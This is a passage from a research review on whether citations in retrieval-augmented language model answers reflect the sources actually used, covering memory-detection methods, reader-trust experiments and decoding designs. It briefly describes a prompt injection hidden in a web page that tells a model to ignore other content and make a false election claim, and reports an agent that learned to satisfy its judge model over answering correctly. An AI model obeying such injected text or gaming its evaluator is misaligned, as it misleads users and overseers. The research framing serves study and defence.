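Chuang and colleagues had LongCite-8B write ten candidate citations for each statement and kept the one with the highest reward, which raised citation F1 on LongBench-Cite from 73.8 to 77.5. Training the model to prefer such citations over its original ones gave 77.9 without any extra candidates, and combining this training with the selection step gave 79.1. The best version of ContextCite scored 68.9 on the same benchmark. Because the selected citations were slightly longer than the originals, the training needed a safeguard to keep the model from simply learning to cite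 more. On HotpotQA, F1 fell from 64.1 to 60.5 without the safeguard and rose to 71.5 with it.

Rewarding influence improved support, which is useful and wasn't obvious in advance. But GPT-4o again judged only support, so the results don't show how often the trained model cites passages it didn't need.

### Do the scores reveal answers from memory?

*Cited but Unused* tests this more directly. It had used value substitutions to label each claim as coming from memory if the model kept the original number, or from the passages if the model adopted the false one. It then checked how well ten methods could separate the two kinds of claim. The table gives average AUROC scores over the six models. ConSens and TrustMargin, which come from other teams, compare probabilities with and without the passages.

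| What the method examines | Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The disputed token, with and without passages | Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.789 |
| | Change in entropy | 0.788 |
| The whole sentence, with and without passages | ConSens | 0.699 |
| | Change in probability | 0.669 |
| The effect of particular passages | Sufficiency | 0.674 |
| | Leave-one-out, sum of scores | 0.615 |
| | Leave-one-out, highest score | 0.613 |
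| | Necessity | 0.594 |
| Support or preference | NLI checker | 0.514 |
| | TrustMargin | 0.462 |

Leave-one-out was somewhat better than chance, and the comparison at the disputed token was clearly the best. Many words in a sentence have nothing to do with the disputed number, so averaging over them obscures a source's influence on it. The researchers also ran ContextCite on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, where it scored 0.507. They reimplemented most of the other methods instead of running the published software, and they didn't test any that use attention or hidden states.

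The best score, the average for the change in entropy, includes the smallest model, which had only six claims from memory. Without that model, the average falls to 0.77. The method also needs the disputed token as input. When it had to search all the numbers in an answer instead, its AUROC on the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 0.760 to 0.668.

The change in entropy works because a model that already knows a fact is confident before it reads any passages. If it would write "1977" without them, adding them hardly changes its distribution. But a model that knows the year may not have taken it from memory. In the substitution tests, the 7-billion-parameter model usually followed the edited passages even when it knew the correct number. It took 13.2% of claims from memory when it knew the number and 2.9% when it didn't.

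Among claims the model already knew, the AUROC fell to 0.651. A detector is most needed in these cases because the model has two possible sources for the same number. The researchers conclude that their best signal shows what the model knew rather than what it used.

Examining models' internal representations hasn't yet shown which source an answer used. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared nine models' internal representations with and without a Wikipedia passage in the input. From these comparisons, they could distinguish passages that were probably in the training data from newer ones, with AUROC between 0.71 and 0.95. They stress that if a model saw a passage in training, it only means the model could have answered from memory, and that their method doesn't certify which source a particular answer used.

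### When is a warning worth giving?

Even an imperfect detector could help if it warned readers about suspicious citations. *Cited but Unused* works out when this pays. Let a false warning cost 1 and a missed claim from memory cost $c$. If a share $q$ of the warnings are right, the average gain per warning is

$$qc - (1 - q) = q(1 + c) - 1$$

This is positive only if $q > 1/(1 + c)$. More than half of the warnings must be right if both errors are equally bad, but only more than a quarter if a miss is three times as bad as a false warning.

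Claims from memory are hard to flag accurately because they are rare. Suppose 80 of 1,000 claims come from memory, and a detector catches 60% of them while wrongly flagging 15% of the others, which is plausible for an AUROC of about 0.8. The detector gives 48 correct warnings and 138 false ones, so only 26% are right. These warnings do more harm than good if a false warning is as bad as a miss, and slightly more good than harm if a miss is three times as bad.

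In the experiment, the warnings' precision never exceeded 45% on ASQA, so they helped no model when a miss and a false warning counted equally. When a miss counted three times as much, warnings reduced the weighted total of errors by 32% for the largest Qwen model, by 7% or less for two others, and not at all for the remaining three. How serious a miss is depends on the use. Someone who only wants to check a fact loses little if a page supports the answer but wasn't its real source. A hospital tracing the effects of a faulty guideline might accept many false warnings to avoid misses.

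### Why did the NLI checker fail?

*Cited but Unused* explains the NLI checker's result by arguing that post-rationalized citations agree with their claims, so a check for support can't catch them. This argument is sound for ordinary documents but doesn't fit the documents in this experiment.

The researchers had replaced the true number everywhere in the passages, so when the 7-billion-parameter model claimed a number from memory, none of its 35 citations pointed to a passage containing that number. For its other claims, 96.5% of the 373 citations did. A plain text search for the number would have caught all 35 bad citations and wrongly flagged only about 13 of the others.

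The NLI checker scored 0.532 on these contradictory passages, close to chance. On average, it rated the claims from memory as better supported than the others. It seems to have failed to detect wrong numbers. Three more checkers gave similar results, but all four are small models of related kinds and may share this weakness. None of them was a large language model, which most recent audits use as a judge.

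A better checker would probably do well on the edited passages, but it would still miss post-rationalized citations in ordinary use, where the passage and the model's memory usually agree. The near-chance scores therefore add little to the argument that checking whether a passage supports a claim can't reveal where the claim came from.

### Contribution and origin

*Cited but Unused* itself mentions a reasonable defence of the methods that did poorly in this comparison. Their designers wanted to measure how much a source contributes to a statement's probability, whereas the comparison tests whether they identify where the statement came from. The Berlin passages contribute almost nothing, because the model would have given the same answer without them. But if someone changed "Berlin" to "Bonn" in both passages, the model might still change its answer to match. Substitution would then suggest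 that the passages matter, even though removal suggests that they don't. Both results can be correct, since removing a passage is a different intervention from contradicting it.

Contribution is also the right thing to measure for some purposes, such as finding instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. A hidden instruction might tell the model to ignore everything else and claim that a candidate has dropped out of an election. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite ranked such instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. The model would never have made the claim by itself, so the source that contributed most to the claim is also where it came from.

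The defence does not cover all of these papers, because some do draw conclusions about where an answer came from. Cohen-Wang and colleagues write that if their method identifies no source, this would indicate that the model used knowledge from training. *Attributing Response to Context* interprets uniformly low scores in much the same way. The comparison fairly tests those claims and gives little reason to accept them.

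Replacing a model's citations with measured influence would also deprive readers of some sources they could use to check an answer. A model may not need a source to state a well-known fact, so the method may name none, even when a retrieved page states the fact clearly. Cohen-Wang and colleagues admit that users may find this unintuitive. Someone who wants to confirm that Berlin is the capital of Germany still needs a page that says so.

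## Do sources help readers judge an answer?

A page that states a fact only helps people who use it. Researchers have studied what people do with the sources under an answer, but their experiments measure different things, and it's easy to confuse them:

- Trust is how reliable people say an answer is.
- Checking is whether they look at its sources.
- Appropriate reliance is accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones.
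- Understanding, as the word is used here, is knowing how the model arrived at its answer.

Links that nobody opens can raise trust in a wrong answer without improving any of the other three.

### Trust in answers with random links

In March 2024, Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people each ask a website ten questions of their own (*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, 2025). ChatGPT wrote the answers, and the software cut them to three sentences. Each person saw zero, one or five citations per answer and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The citations were small numbers, and a web address appeared only when someone moved the mouse over a number.

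Some participants got relevant links, while others got random ones from earlier participants' questions. The software found the relevant links by searching Google for the finished answers, so the answers didn't come from those links either.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five citations was not statistically significant. In a regression that adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, relevant links raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no links, and trust was 0.27 points lower with random links than with relevant ones.

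The paper's abstract reports that citations increased trust "even when the citations were random", but the published results don't establish this. Subtracting one estimate from the other shows that trust was only 0.13 points higher with random links than with no links. Judging by the group sizes, the standard error of that difference is about 0.1, so it could easily be due to chance. The paper directly compares random links with no links only for answers whose links people had checked. Trust in those answers averaged 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without links, and this difference wasn't significant either (p = 0.38). Any increase in trust from random links would therefore have come from answers whose links nobody checked.

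The lower trust in random links is also puzzling because people couldn't know where a link led unless they moved the mouse over it, and they did that for only 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.8%). To lower the overall average by 0.27 points, the random links would have had to reduce trust in the checked answers by more than two points, which doesn't fit with an average of 7.55. One bad link might have made people trust later answers less, but Ding and colleagues found no such drop. Much of the gap may therefore be a chance difference between the 87 people who got random links and the 110 who got relevant ones. The regression treats ten ratings from the same person as independent, which makes such differences look more certain than they are.

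Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, give better evidence that links raise trust regardless of their quality. Their much larger experiment used 4,927 people representative of US adults and answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime. Reference links made people trust the answers more and more willing to share them with a friend, whether the links were valid, broken or invented, and valid links had no greater effect. The effect was larger among people without a college degree. It was significant for only three of the nine questions when each was considered separately, so it may be small or depend on the subject.

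Real users show a similar preference when they vote. In the Search Arena data, Miroyan and colleagues found that people favoured answers with more citations, and that citations contradicting the text had no significant effect on their votes. There may have been too few such cases to detect an effect. Longer answers also won more votes, and answers with many citations may be better in ways the analysis didn't capture.

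Not every experiment finds that sources raise trust. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Adding source icons didn't significantly change trust or perceived accuracy. Participants couldn't open the sources, and they barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, rating their accuracy at 3.78 and 3.63 out of 5 respectively. One of the wrong answers recommended watering a snake plant every day. Once people learned whether the answer was right, their trust depended heavily on that and no longer on which indicator they had seen.

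### How many people check?

Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 US chatbot users, and 94.7% said they verified some answers but not all. Another 3.9% said they never did, and 1.4% said they always did. The most common methods included searching elsewhere online and reviewing the sources the chatbot gave.

Experiments that record behaviour show less checking, although the rate depends on the setting. In the study by Ding and colleagues, 42% of the people who had citations moved the mouse over at least one, but this is a generous measure of checking because it reveals only an address, not the page. In an online experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), people clicked on a source in 26% of the tasks that offered any, and 189 of 308 people never clicked on one. The rate was 64% in a smaller study by the same team, where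 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, and people probably check more when a researcher is listening.

Checking and trust are linked, but it is unclear which affects the other. Ding and colleagues found that people trusted an answer less when they had checked its citations. They may have checked because they already doubted the answer, or seeing the cited addresses may have made them doubt it. In Li and Aral's experiment, adding links led people to click more and spend more time on the answers. People who trusted the AI answers more spent less time evaluating them.

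### Reliance on right and wrong answers

Kim and colleagues tested whether sources help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They wrote factual questions with two possible answers and kept twelve that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly. One was whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil (it's about half). Each participant answered eight questions and saw one response to each from a fictional assistant called Theta.

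Theta's answer could be right or wrong, and it could come with or without an explanation and with or without three clickable sources. Every participant saw each of the eight combinations once. An "explanation" here means details that support the answer, not an account of how a model produced it. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

| | Answer only | With an explanation | With sources | With both |
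|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised agreement by 11.0 percentage points when Theta was right and by 4.6 points when it was wrong. Sources raised agreement by 6.2 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 10.0 points when it was wrong. In the regression, the effect of sources depended on whether the answer was right (an interaction of −0.83 in log-odds, p = 0.002). Adding sources to an explanation lowered agreement with wrong answers by only 5.9 points.

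Even with sources alone, more than two thirds of people accepted a wrong answer. Since Theta was right half the time, the overall share of correct answers rose from 44.5% with neither feature to 52.6% with sources, barely better than guessing. But the questions were unusually hard, and the wrong answer tended to look more plausible.

The best format depends on how often the assistant is right. If that share is $a$, the expected percentage of correct answers from readers is

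$$73.4a + 31.8(1-a)$$

with sources alone, and

$$79.9a + 23.1(1-a)$$

with both sources and an explanation. The two are equal at about $a = 0.57$. Above that level, readers do better overall with both, even though the explanation makes them worse at catching mistakes. This calculation assumes that people would treat a more accurate assistant in the same way, which Kim and colleagues didn't test.

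The sources helped, although they hadn't produced Theta's answers. Kim and colleagues had taken the answers from ChatGPT and the sources from Perplexity. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so when an answer was wrong, they often contained evidence against it. Forty-five people wrote that they had departed from Theta's answer when it conflicted with the sources. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked on a source were correct 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway, and they still usually answered incorrectly.

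These results are compatible with those of Ding and colleagues, who let people ask about anything and recorded how much they trusted the answers, but not whether the answers were right. The extra trust may have been justified in many cases. Kim and colleagues measured how well people did on hard questions with known answers, and their ratings show that sources can both raise trust and help people reject wrong answers. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources raised people's rating of how well it justified its answer from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7, but fewer people accepted the answer. A likely reason is that people who didn't open the sources were impressed by them, while some of those who did saw that they contradicted the answer.

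### When a source seems to support a mistake

Sources may give less protection in ordinary RAG, because a passage that misled the model can also mislead the reader. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, a RAG assistant for dermatology, with 46 physicians. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For every question, they first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

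The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When a physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right, the outcome depended strongly on whether the physician thought a citation supported CORA's answer.

| | No citation seemed supportive | At least one seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right, and the physician adopted its answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
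| CORA was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

The second row is worrying, but it covers only 48 decisions. The physicians also judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who found the answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it in them. And since every physician got citations, the study can't show how much of the overall improvement came from the citations and how much from a second look at the question.

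Chanda and colleagues blame the display of citations, which made wrong answers look well founded, rather than the physicians' judgement of the passages. An outdated or mistaken source can support a false claim, so they go too far when they write that no cited source could truly have supported a wrong answer. A careful reader of such a source would make the same mistake as the model and would need another source to discover it. The sources in Kim's experiment could reveal such errors because they had been found separately from the answers.

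The form of the evidence matters too. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check details that an AI system had extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the details were deliberately wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the words of the answer, and a third had a language model's explanation of the answer.

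People with the three paragraphs judged the answers about as well as those with the full article, and faster. The explanations also saved time, but people who read them missed more errors, partly because Irons and colleagues had told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. The model sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. The paragraphs came from a simple word-matching search and were useful even though they contained no information about how the system had produced its answers.

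Evidence that records the process can also help. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes a chatbot that analyses data about sequences of events and cites the steps and results of its analysis. People judged correct claims to be more accurate and incorrect claims to be less accurate with these citations than with no explanation. But the cited results are also evidence for or against the claim, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from knowing the claim's origin and how much came from being able to check it.

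More detailed evidence doesn't necessarily change what people do. In a study of 26 researchers, *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary citations with an interface that splits answers and papers into separate claims and marks the unsupported ones. The researchers trusted the model less with this interface, but they didn't rewrite its text any more than with ordinary citations. The study measured how much of the text they changed, so it doesn't show whether they changed the right parts. They may have wanted to check more but lacked the time.

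### Do readers know where an answer came from?

None of these experiments measured whether people understood how the model produced its answer, but interviews suggest that some people believe the sources show this. *How does AI chat change search behaviors?* (2023) reports that several people who used a search engine with an AI chat assumed the chat had summarized the search results. One described its answers as the same sort of material, "just sort of summarized". The paper calls this a fundamental misunderstanding, although some of those pages may have been in the model's training data.

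In the think-aloud study by Kim and colleagues, nine of the 16 participants thought ChatGPT's responses at least partly explained how it had arrived at its answers. Two of them got that impression from the sources. One said that a citation implies "I'm giving you this information because it came from this source". Three people who knew a lot about language models strongly rejected the idea that ChatGPT could explain itself in this way. One of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed said a link made it seem as if the system "actually went in and did research". These groups are too small to show how common such beliefs are.

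A better test would have people predict what the model will do. Researchers already use this approach, called counterfactual simulation, to test the explanations that models write about their own answers. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), people used such an explanation to predict how the model would answer related questions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also measures how much an explanation improves these predictions. Participants were told to predict the model's answer even if they thought it was wrong.

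Both papers change the question and do not include sources. No study seems to have asked readers to predict how an answer would change if a cited source were missing. Such a study would be fairly easy to run. Readers would see an answer with its cited passages and predict whether the model would still give that answer without one of them. The researchers would then remove that passage and run the model again. A reader who assumes that answers depend on their citations might predict that a model would stop answering "Berlin" without the passage about Germany's capital, and would be wrong. The same prediction about the year a small museum opened might be right.

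The study would need a second group who made the predictions without seeing citations. People can guess that a model remembers the capital of Germany better than the history of a small museum, so the citations would have helped only if the group that saw them predicted more accurately.

### Does a reader need to know?

On one view, readers need only a source they can check. *Epistemic Alignment* (2025) describes a chain from the question to the model's response, its citations, the evidence in the sources and finally validation. A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist, doesn't support the response or is unreliable. None of these failures depends on whether the model used the source. People also cite sources they didn't use, as when they remember a date and then look for a page to show a friend. Irons and colleagues' experiment supports this view, since paragraphs found by matching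 words were enough to help people judge the answers.

The opposing view is that citations have more than one purpose. *Data Citation for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes verification, credit for the people who did the work, and provenance (where the information came from). A page that a search finds after the model has answered can help readers verify the answer. But citing it credits someone whose work may not have contributed to the answer, and misleads readers about where the information came from.

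Where an answer came from can also matter when a reader checks it. A reader who sees a passage that agrees with the answer may count the two as independent evidence. If the model copied the answer from the passage, the passage is the only evidence. If the model answered from memory, the passage could be independent evidence, unless the software chose it because it agreed with the answer, as in *Attributed Question Answering*.

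Bayes' rule shows how much difference this makes. Finding a supporting passage changes the odds that a claim is true as follows:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{passage found} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{passage found} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

Suppose a model answers from memory and is right 70% of the time. If software then looks for any page that contains the model's answer, it might find one for 95% of true answers and 60% of false ones, because the web contains many mistakes. Finding a page then raises the probability that the answer is right from 70% to only 79%. Now suppose the software searches using the question alone, and the top passage states the model's answer for 80% of true answers and 5% of false ones. A match then raises the probability from 70% to 97%.

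A passage can provide stronger evidence for an answer the model gave from memory than for one it copied from the passage. But it adds little evidence if the software chose the passage to match the answer, or if the model learned the fact from the same text in training. A model that remembers an error from Wikipedia and then cites Wikipedia still has only one source for it. *LaunderBench* (2026) raises a similar problem with multiple citations, because existing checks of support don't test whether apparently separate sources all got a claim from the same place.

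These calculations use only the fact that the software found a supporting page. Someone who opens the page and knows it to be reliable has better evidence, and it hardly matters to them how the model arrived at the claim. This is a good defence of citations added afterwards, but it depends on people reading the page, and most of the people in these experiments didn't. They have to rely on the system that attached the source for any claim they don't check. Readers could reasonably rely on a system that had proved to cite supporting sources almost every time, wherever its answers came from, but audits of current products still find many claims without support.

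## Which designs keep text both readable and traceable?

Several research teams have tried to make cited answers more dependable by changing how the model writes or by correcting its citations afterwards. These designs have different benefits. One that quotes sources exactly, for example, can still place a quotation in a sentence that the source doesn't support.

| Design | Does the wording match a source? | Does the source support the sentence? | Did the source produce the sentence? |
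|---|---|---|---|
| Select quotations, then write from them | Only in the selected quotations | Usually | Probably, though other text may contribute |
| Copy under a constraint | Yes, inside the brackets | Not guaranteed | It supplies the words in brackets |
| Context-aware decoding | Not guaranteed | More often when memory disagrees | Sources as a group gain influence |
| Reward the use of evidence | Not guaranteed | More often, according to a judge model | Untested |
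| Label internal knowledge | In extracts from documents | More often | The model reports it, sometimes wrongly |
| Repair citations afterwards | Not guaranteed | More often | Unchanged |

### Selecting quotations first

Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, have the model choose its evidence before it writes. Their method has three steps:

1. The model copies out the parts of the documents that matter for the task. Software looks for each quotation in the documents and drops any it can't find.
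2. The model sorts the quotations into groups, one for each sentence it will write, and puts the groups in order.
3. It writes the sentences one at a time, and each group becomes the citation for its sentence.

In the last step, the model generates sentence $s_{i+1}$ from

$$p(s_{i+1} \mid s_{1:i},\ C_{i+1})$$

where $C_{i+1}$ is the group of quotations for that sentence and $s_{1:i}$ are the sentences so far. The earlier sentences help the text read as a whole. In a check of 113 sentences, about 30% fitted the text better when the model had the earlier ones in its input, mostly because it could refer back to people and things it had mentioned.

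People compared the method with the ALCE prompt, which asks for citations during writing. Both used an early version of Gemini.

| | Summaries, ALCE prompt | Summaries, quotations first | Answers, ALCE prompt | Answers, quotations first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency (1 to 5) | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Sentences with full support | 89.3% | 79.9% | 87.6% | 94.4% |
| Seconds to check a text | 47 | 22 | 59 | 35 |

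Choosing quotations first didn't make the text less fluent, and it cut checking time by about half. Summaries written this way had lower support, partly because the test was stricter. For each summary sentence, the ALCE prompt cites whole documents totaling about 840 tokens, while the new method cites about 75 tokens. The longer text is more likely to contain support for the sentence.

The method restricts the model less than it seems to, because the software marks the chosen quotations inside the documents and the surrounding text stays in the model's input when it writes. Slobodkin and colleagues examined 109 sentences that lacked full support and found that about 42% had partial support. The missing details were often in the same sentence as the quotation or in the next sentence, so the model had apparently used text that it didn't cite.

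The version that people rated also combines the second and third steps, so the model writes its plan and its sentences in a single run, and nothing forces the sentences to follow the plan. If the model instead wrote the sentences in a separate run with only the quotations as input, as in the quotation-based systems of Worledge and colleagues, the neighbouring text could not influence them, but parametric memory still could.

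### Copying under a constraint

Some readers need the exact words of a source. An aircraft mechanic, for example, can't rely on a paraphrase of a safety limit in a maintenance manual. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, by researchers at the University of Toulouse and Airbus Protect, describes a system for such cases.

The model writes freely until it generates an opening square bracket. From then on, the software allows only tokens that continue an unbroken stretch of text from the retrieved passages, or a closing bracket. If $l_t(v)$ is the logit of token $v$ and $F_t$ is the set of tokens that continue the stretch, the new logit is

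$$l'_t(v) = \begin{cases} l_t(v) & \text{if } v \in F_t \text{ or } v \text{ is the closing bracket} \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A logit of $-\infty$ means a probability of zero. If the passage contains "August 2, 1955" and the model has written "August" inside the brackets, it can continue with "2" but not with "1955".

With prompting alone, 37% to 96% of quotations were exact, depending on the model and dataset. One passage described a test for air traffic controllers as open to "anyone", which the model misquoted in brackets as "anyone in the general public". With the constraint, 98% to 100% of quotations were exact. The exceptions seem to occur when the model generates the bracket and the next letter as a single token, which doesn't trigger the constraint.

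An exact quotation can still mislead. If a source states that a drug is "not approved for children", the constraint would allow the sentence "The drug is [approved for children]". Another copying system in the paper's tests had to report that 117 planes had flown without meeting safety rules, but it copied only one digit of the number and wrote 11. The paper acknowledges that its guarantee doesn't cover the model's choice of what to quote.

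The constraint does give the source a causal role that ordinary citations lack. If someone replaced 1955 with a false year throughout the passages, a model that had learned 1955 in training could still write it, but only outside the brackets. Training may still affect which text the model quotes, though, since a model that has learned 1955 is more likely to pick that year from a passage with several dates.

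The paper's claim that fluency hardly suffers rests on three automatic measures. ROUGE-L counts the words that appear in the same order in an answer and a reference answer. BERTScore compares the meanings of the two texts using a model's internal representations. MAUVE compares a set of outputs with a set of reference texts. The constraint changed average ROUGE-L from 0.447 to 0.445 for Llama, from 0.472 to 0.461 for Qwen and from 0.435 to 0.444 for Mistral.

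These scores suggest that the constraint didn't make the answers much less like the references. They don't measure whether a person would find the joins between quotations and free text awkward. The comparison is also with answers that already contain bracketed quotations, and many of the reference answers have the same choppy format, so the scores are weak evidence of how the answers would compare with ordinary prose.

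Mistral's average MAUVE score rose from 0.678 to 0.766 with the constraint, but the gain depends on a set of medical questions that test fluency poorly because their reference answers are only about five tokens long. The paper states that it uses this set only to test extraction. When the set is excluded, the constraint lowers the average from 0.746 to 0.726. The paper recommends adding human evaluation, which would be the obvious way to settle whether the constraint improves fluency.

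### Giving the source more weight

Context-aware decoding gives retrieved text more influence without requiring quotations. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for cases in which a model ignores a document that contradicts what it learned in training. In the paper's example, the document lists Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but the model still answers that there were two.

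The software computes the probability of each next token with and without the document, then combines them:

$$p(y) \propto \frac{p(y \mid \text{context})^{1+\alpha}}{p(y \mid \text{no context})^{\alpha}}$$

The setting $\alpha$ controls the strength of the effect, and $\alpha = 0$ gives ordinary decoding. Suppose a model is choosing between the date in its source and a different date that it remembers. With $\alpha = 1$, the calculation is:

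| | With context | Without context | First number squared, divided by the second | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source's date | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Remembered date | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The source raised the probability of the date it states from 0.1 to 0.4, and the formula raises it further to 0.8. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the result would be 0.62.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on NQ-Swap, a dataset that replaces the correct answer in each document with another name or date. With the method, a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model gave answers that matched the altered document 37.7% of the time, up from 9.6%. News summaries written with the method also scored higher on automatic measures of consistency with their articles.

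The formula doesn't account for whether the source is right. If the source's date in the example is a misprint, the probability of an error doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. The method can even make an error more likely than a correct answer to which the model had given a much higher probability. Suppose the misprint has a probability of 0.01 without the source and 0.1 with it, and the correct date has the remaining probability in each case. With $\alpha = 1$, the misprint's probability becomes 0.55.

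Newer models show both effects. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) tested six open models on multiple-choice questions with passages that argue for a false answer. The models chose the false answer 63.6% of the time with ordinary sampling and 73.7% with context-aware decoding. The higher rate is an improvement on this benchmark, which measures whether models follow the passage. On ordinary passages, context-aware decoding lowered scores by 2.1 points on average and made 7.1% of previously correct answers wrong.

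Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, give an example of context-aware decoding spoiling a correct answer. The question was who played Dumbledore after the first actor died, and the passage included the answer, Michael Gambon. The model answered correctly with and without the passage, but with context-aware decoding it answered Richard Harris, the first actor. The passage's mention of the first actor may have raised Harris's very low probability, and the formula may then have magnified that increase.

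Lee and colleagues trace part of the problem to the prompt. The prompt without a passage also lacks the instruction to use one, so comparing it with the full prompt mixes the effect of the passage with the effect of the instruction. To separate the two, they compare the full prompt with one that tells the model to ignore the passage and with another that contains an unrelated passage, giving the first comparison twice the weight of the second. This raised scores by 7.2 points on passages that contradicted the model's memory and by 0.8 points on ordinary ones, and it made only 3.7% of right answers wrong.

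Tao and Agrawal's method instead chooses, at each token, between the model's predictions with and without the passage. If the two are similar and the model is confident without the passage, the method uses the prediction made without it. Otherwise it nearly always uses the other. The method preserved correct answers much better than context-aware decoding, but in a sample of 100 questions it gave little protection against misleading passages. Llama-3.1-8B answered 50% correctly with no passage. With a misleading passage, it answered 29% correctly without the new method and 31% with it.

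A system like this could log which prediction supplied each token, although Tao and Agrawal don't propose this. The log would be least informative when the predictions with and without the passage agree, which is when readers most need it. The software then uses the prediction made without the passage, but either the passage or the model's memory could have supplied the fact.

These experiments score only the answers, not the citations. Context-aware decoding makes an answer depend more on the retrieved text as a whole, but a model given ten passages still has to select which one to cite.

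### Mixing in the model's own phrasing

Giving the source more weight also encourages copying. Yang, Si and Lin (2025), in *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*, observed that context-aware decoding often repeated the source without responding to the user. Their method, CoDe, blends the two predictions:

$$p(y) \propto p(y \mid \text{context})^{\alpha}\ p(y \mid \text{no context})^{1-\alpha}$$

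Here $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. It rises when the prediction with the source is more confident, and when the two predictions differ more.

This blend always moves the result towards memory. For the two dates in the worked example, the paper's preferred settings give an $\alpha$ of about 0.65, which lowers the probability of the source's date from 0.4 to 0.26. A second step compensates for this by adding a bonus for tokens that resemble words in the source or attend strongly to it. A judge model found 90.8% of replies consistent with the source with this step and 85.5% without it, compared with 86.9% for greedy decoding.

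Five people compared replies that Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters wrote for 200 conversations. For creativity, they preferred CoDe 1.25 times as often as greedy decoding and 5.5 times as often as context-aware decoding. For naturalness, they preferred it 1.5 times as often as greedy decoding. They also rated it best for faithfulness, which here means consistency with the source.

The human ratings are better evidence about readability than word overlap, but these ratios don't show how often people saw no difference, and the model is old. On an automatic measure of how far replies avoid copying, CoDe scored 29.9 and greedy decoding 30.0, so the gain in creativity over greedy decoding may be small. CoDe clearly reads better than context-aware decoding, which scored 21.7. It reads better because it is designed to take some of its wording from the model's memory, so not every word can be traced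 to the source.

### Rewarding the use of evidence

Search agents rewarded only for correct answers have no particular reason to use their evidence well. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, add rewards for what the agent writes between its searches. Their agent alternates between notes, searches and retrieved text before it answers. The reward is

$$R = R_{\text{correct}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{evidence}} + 0.02\,R_{\text{answer}}$$

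where $R_{\text{evidence}}$ measures whether the notes make proper use of the text just retrieved, and $R_{\text{answer}}$ checks whether the final answer appears in the last notes. A model with 14 billion parameters judges the use of evidence, after training on about 24,000 verdicts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It agreed with one of the researchers on 91 of 100 examples.

The best version left out the third term. Averaged over seven datasets, its score for using evidence rose from 0.608 to 0.697, and the share of correct answers rose from 43.1% to 44.7%. The small gain in accuracy suggests that rewarding evidence use needn't make answers worse. The gain in evidence use is harder to interpret because the same judge model supplied both the rewards and the final scores.

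The timing of the evidence reward also mattered. When it applied from the start of training, the evidence score reached 0.766 but accuracy was only 43.3%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the agent had learned to prioritize satisfying the judge over finding answers. They therefore trained for correctness alone at first and introduced the evidence reward gradually.

Another result shows why a judge who reads the notes can't establish what the agent used. An existing agent, trained with an extra reward for following the required format, scored only 0.363 for using evidence and often went straight to another search without discussing what it had found. Yet it answered 43.6% of questions correctly, about as many as the agent that scored 0.608. It must have either used the documents without writing about them or relied on memory, and a judge can't tell which from its notes.

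Zhou and colleagues' reward encourages text that looks well grounded, whereas SelfCite's reward depends on how removing sources changes the probability of a statement. Combining the two seems possible, but removing evidence during a long search could change every later search.

### Labelling what the model remembered

A system can also show readers when a claim has no retrieved source. Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation*, train models to list document extracts as references, along with statements from the model's internal knowledge that each carry a confidence score.

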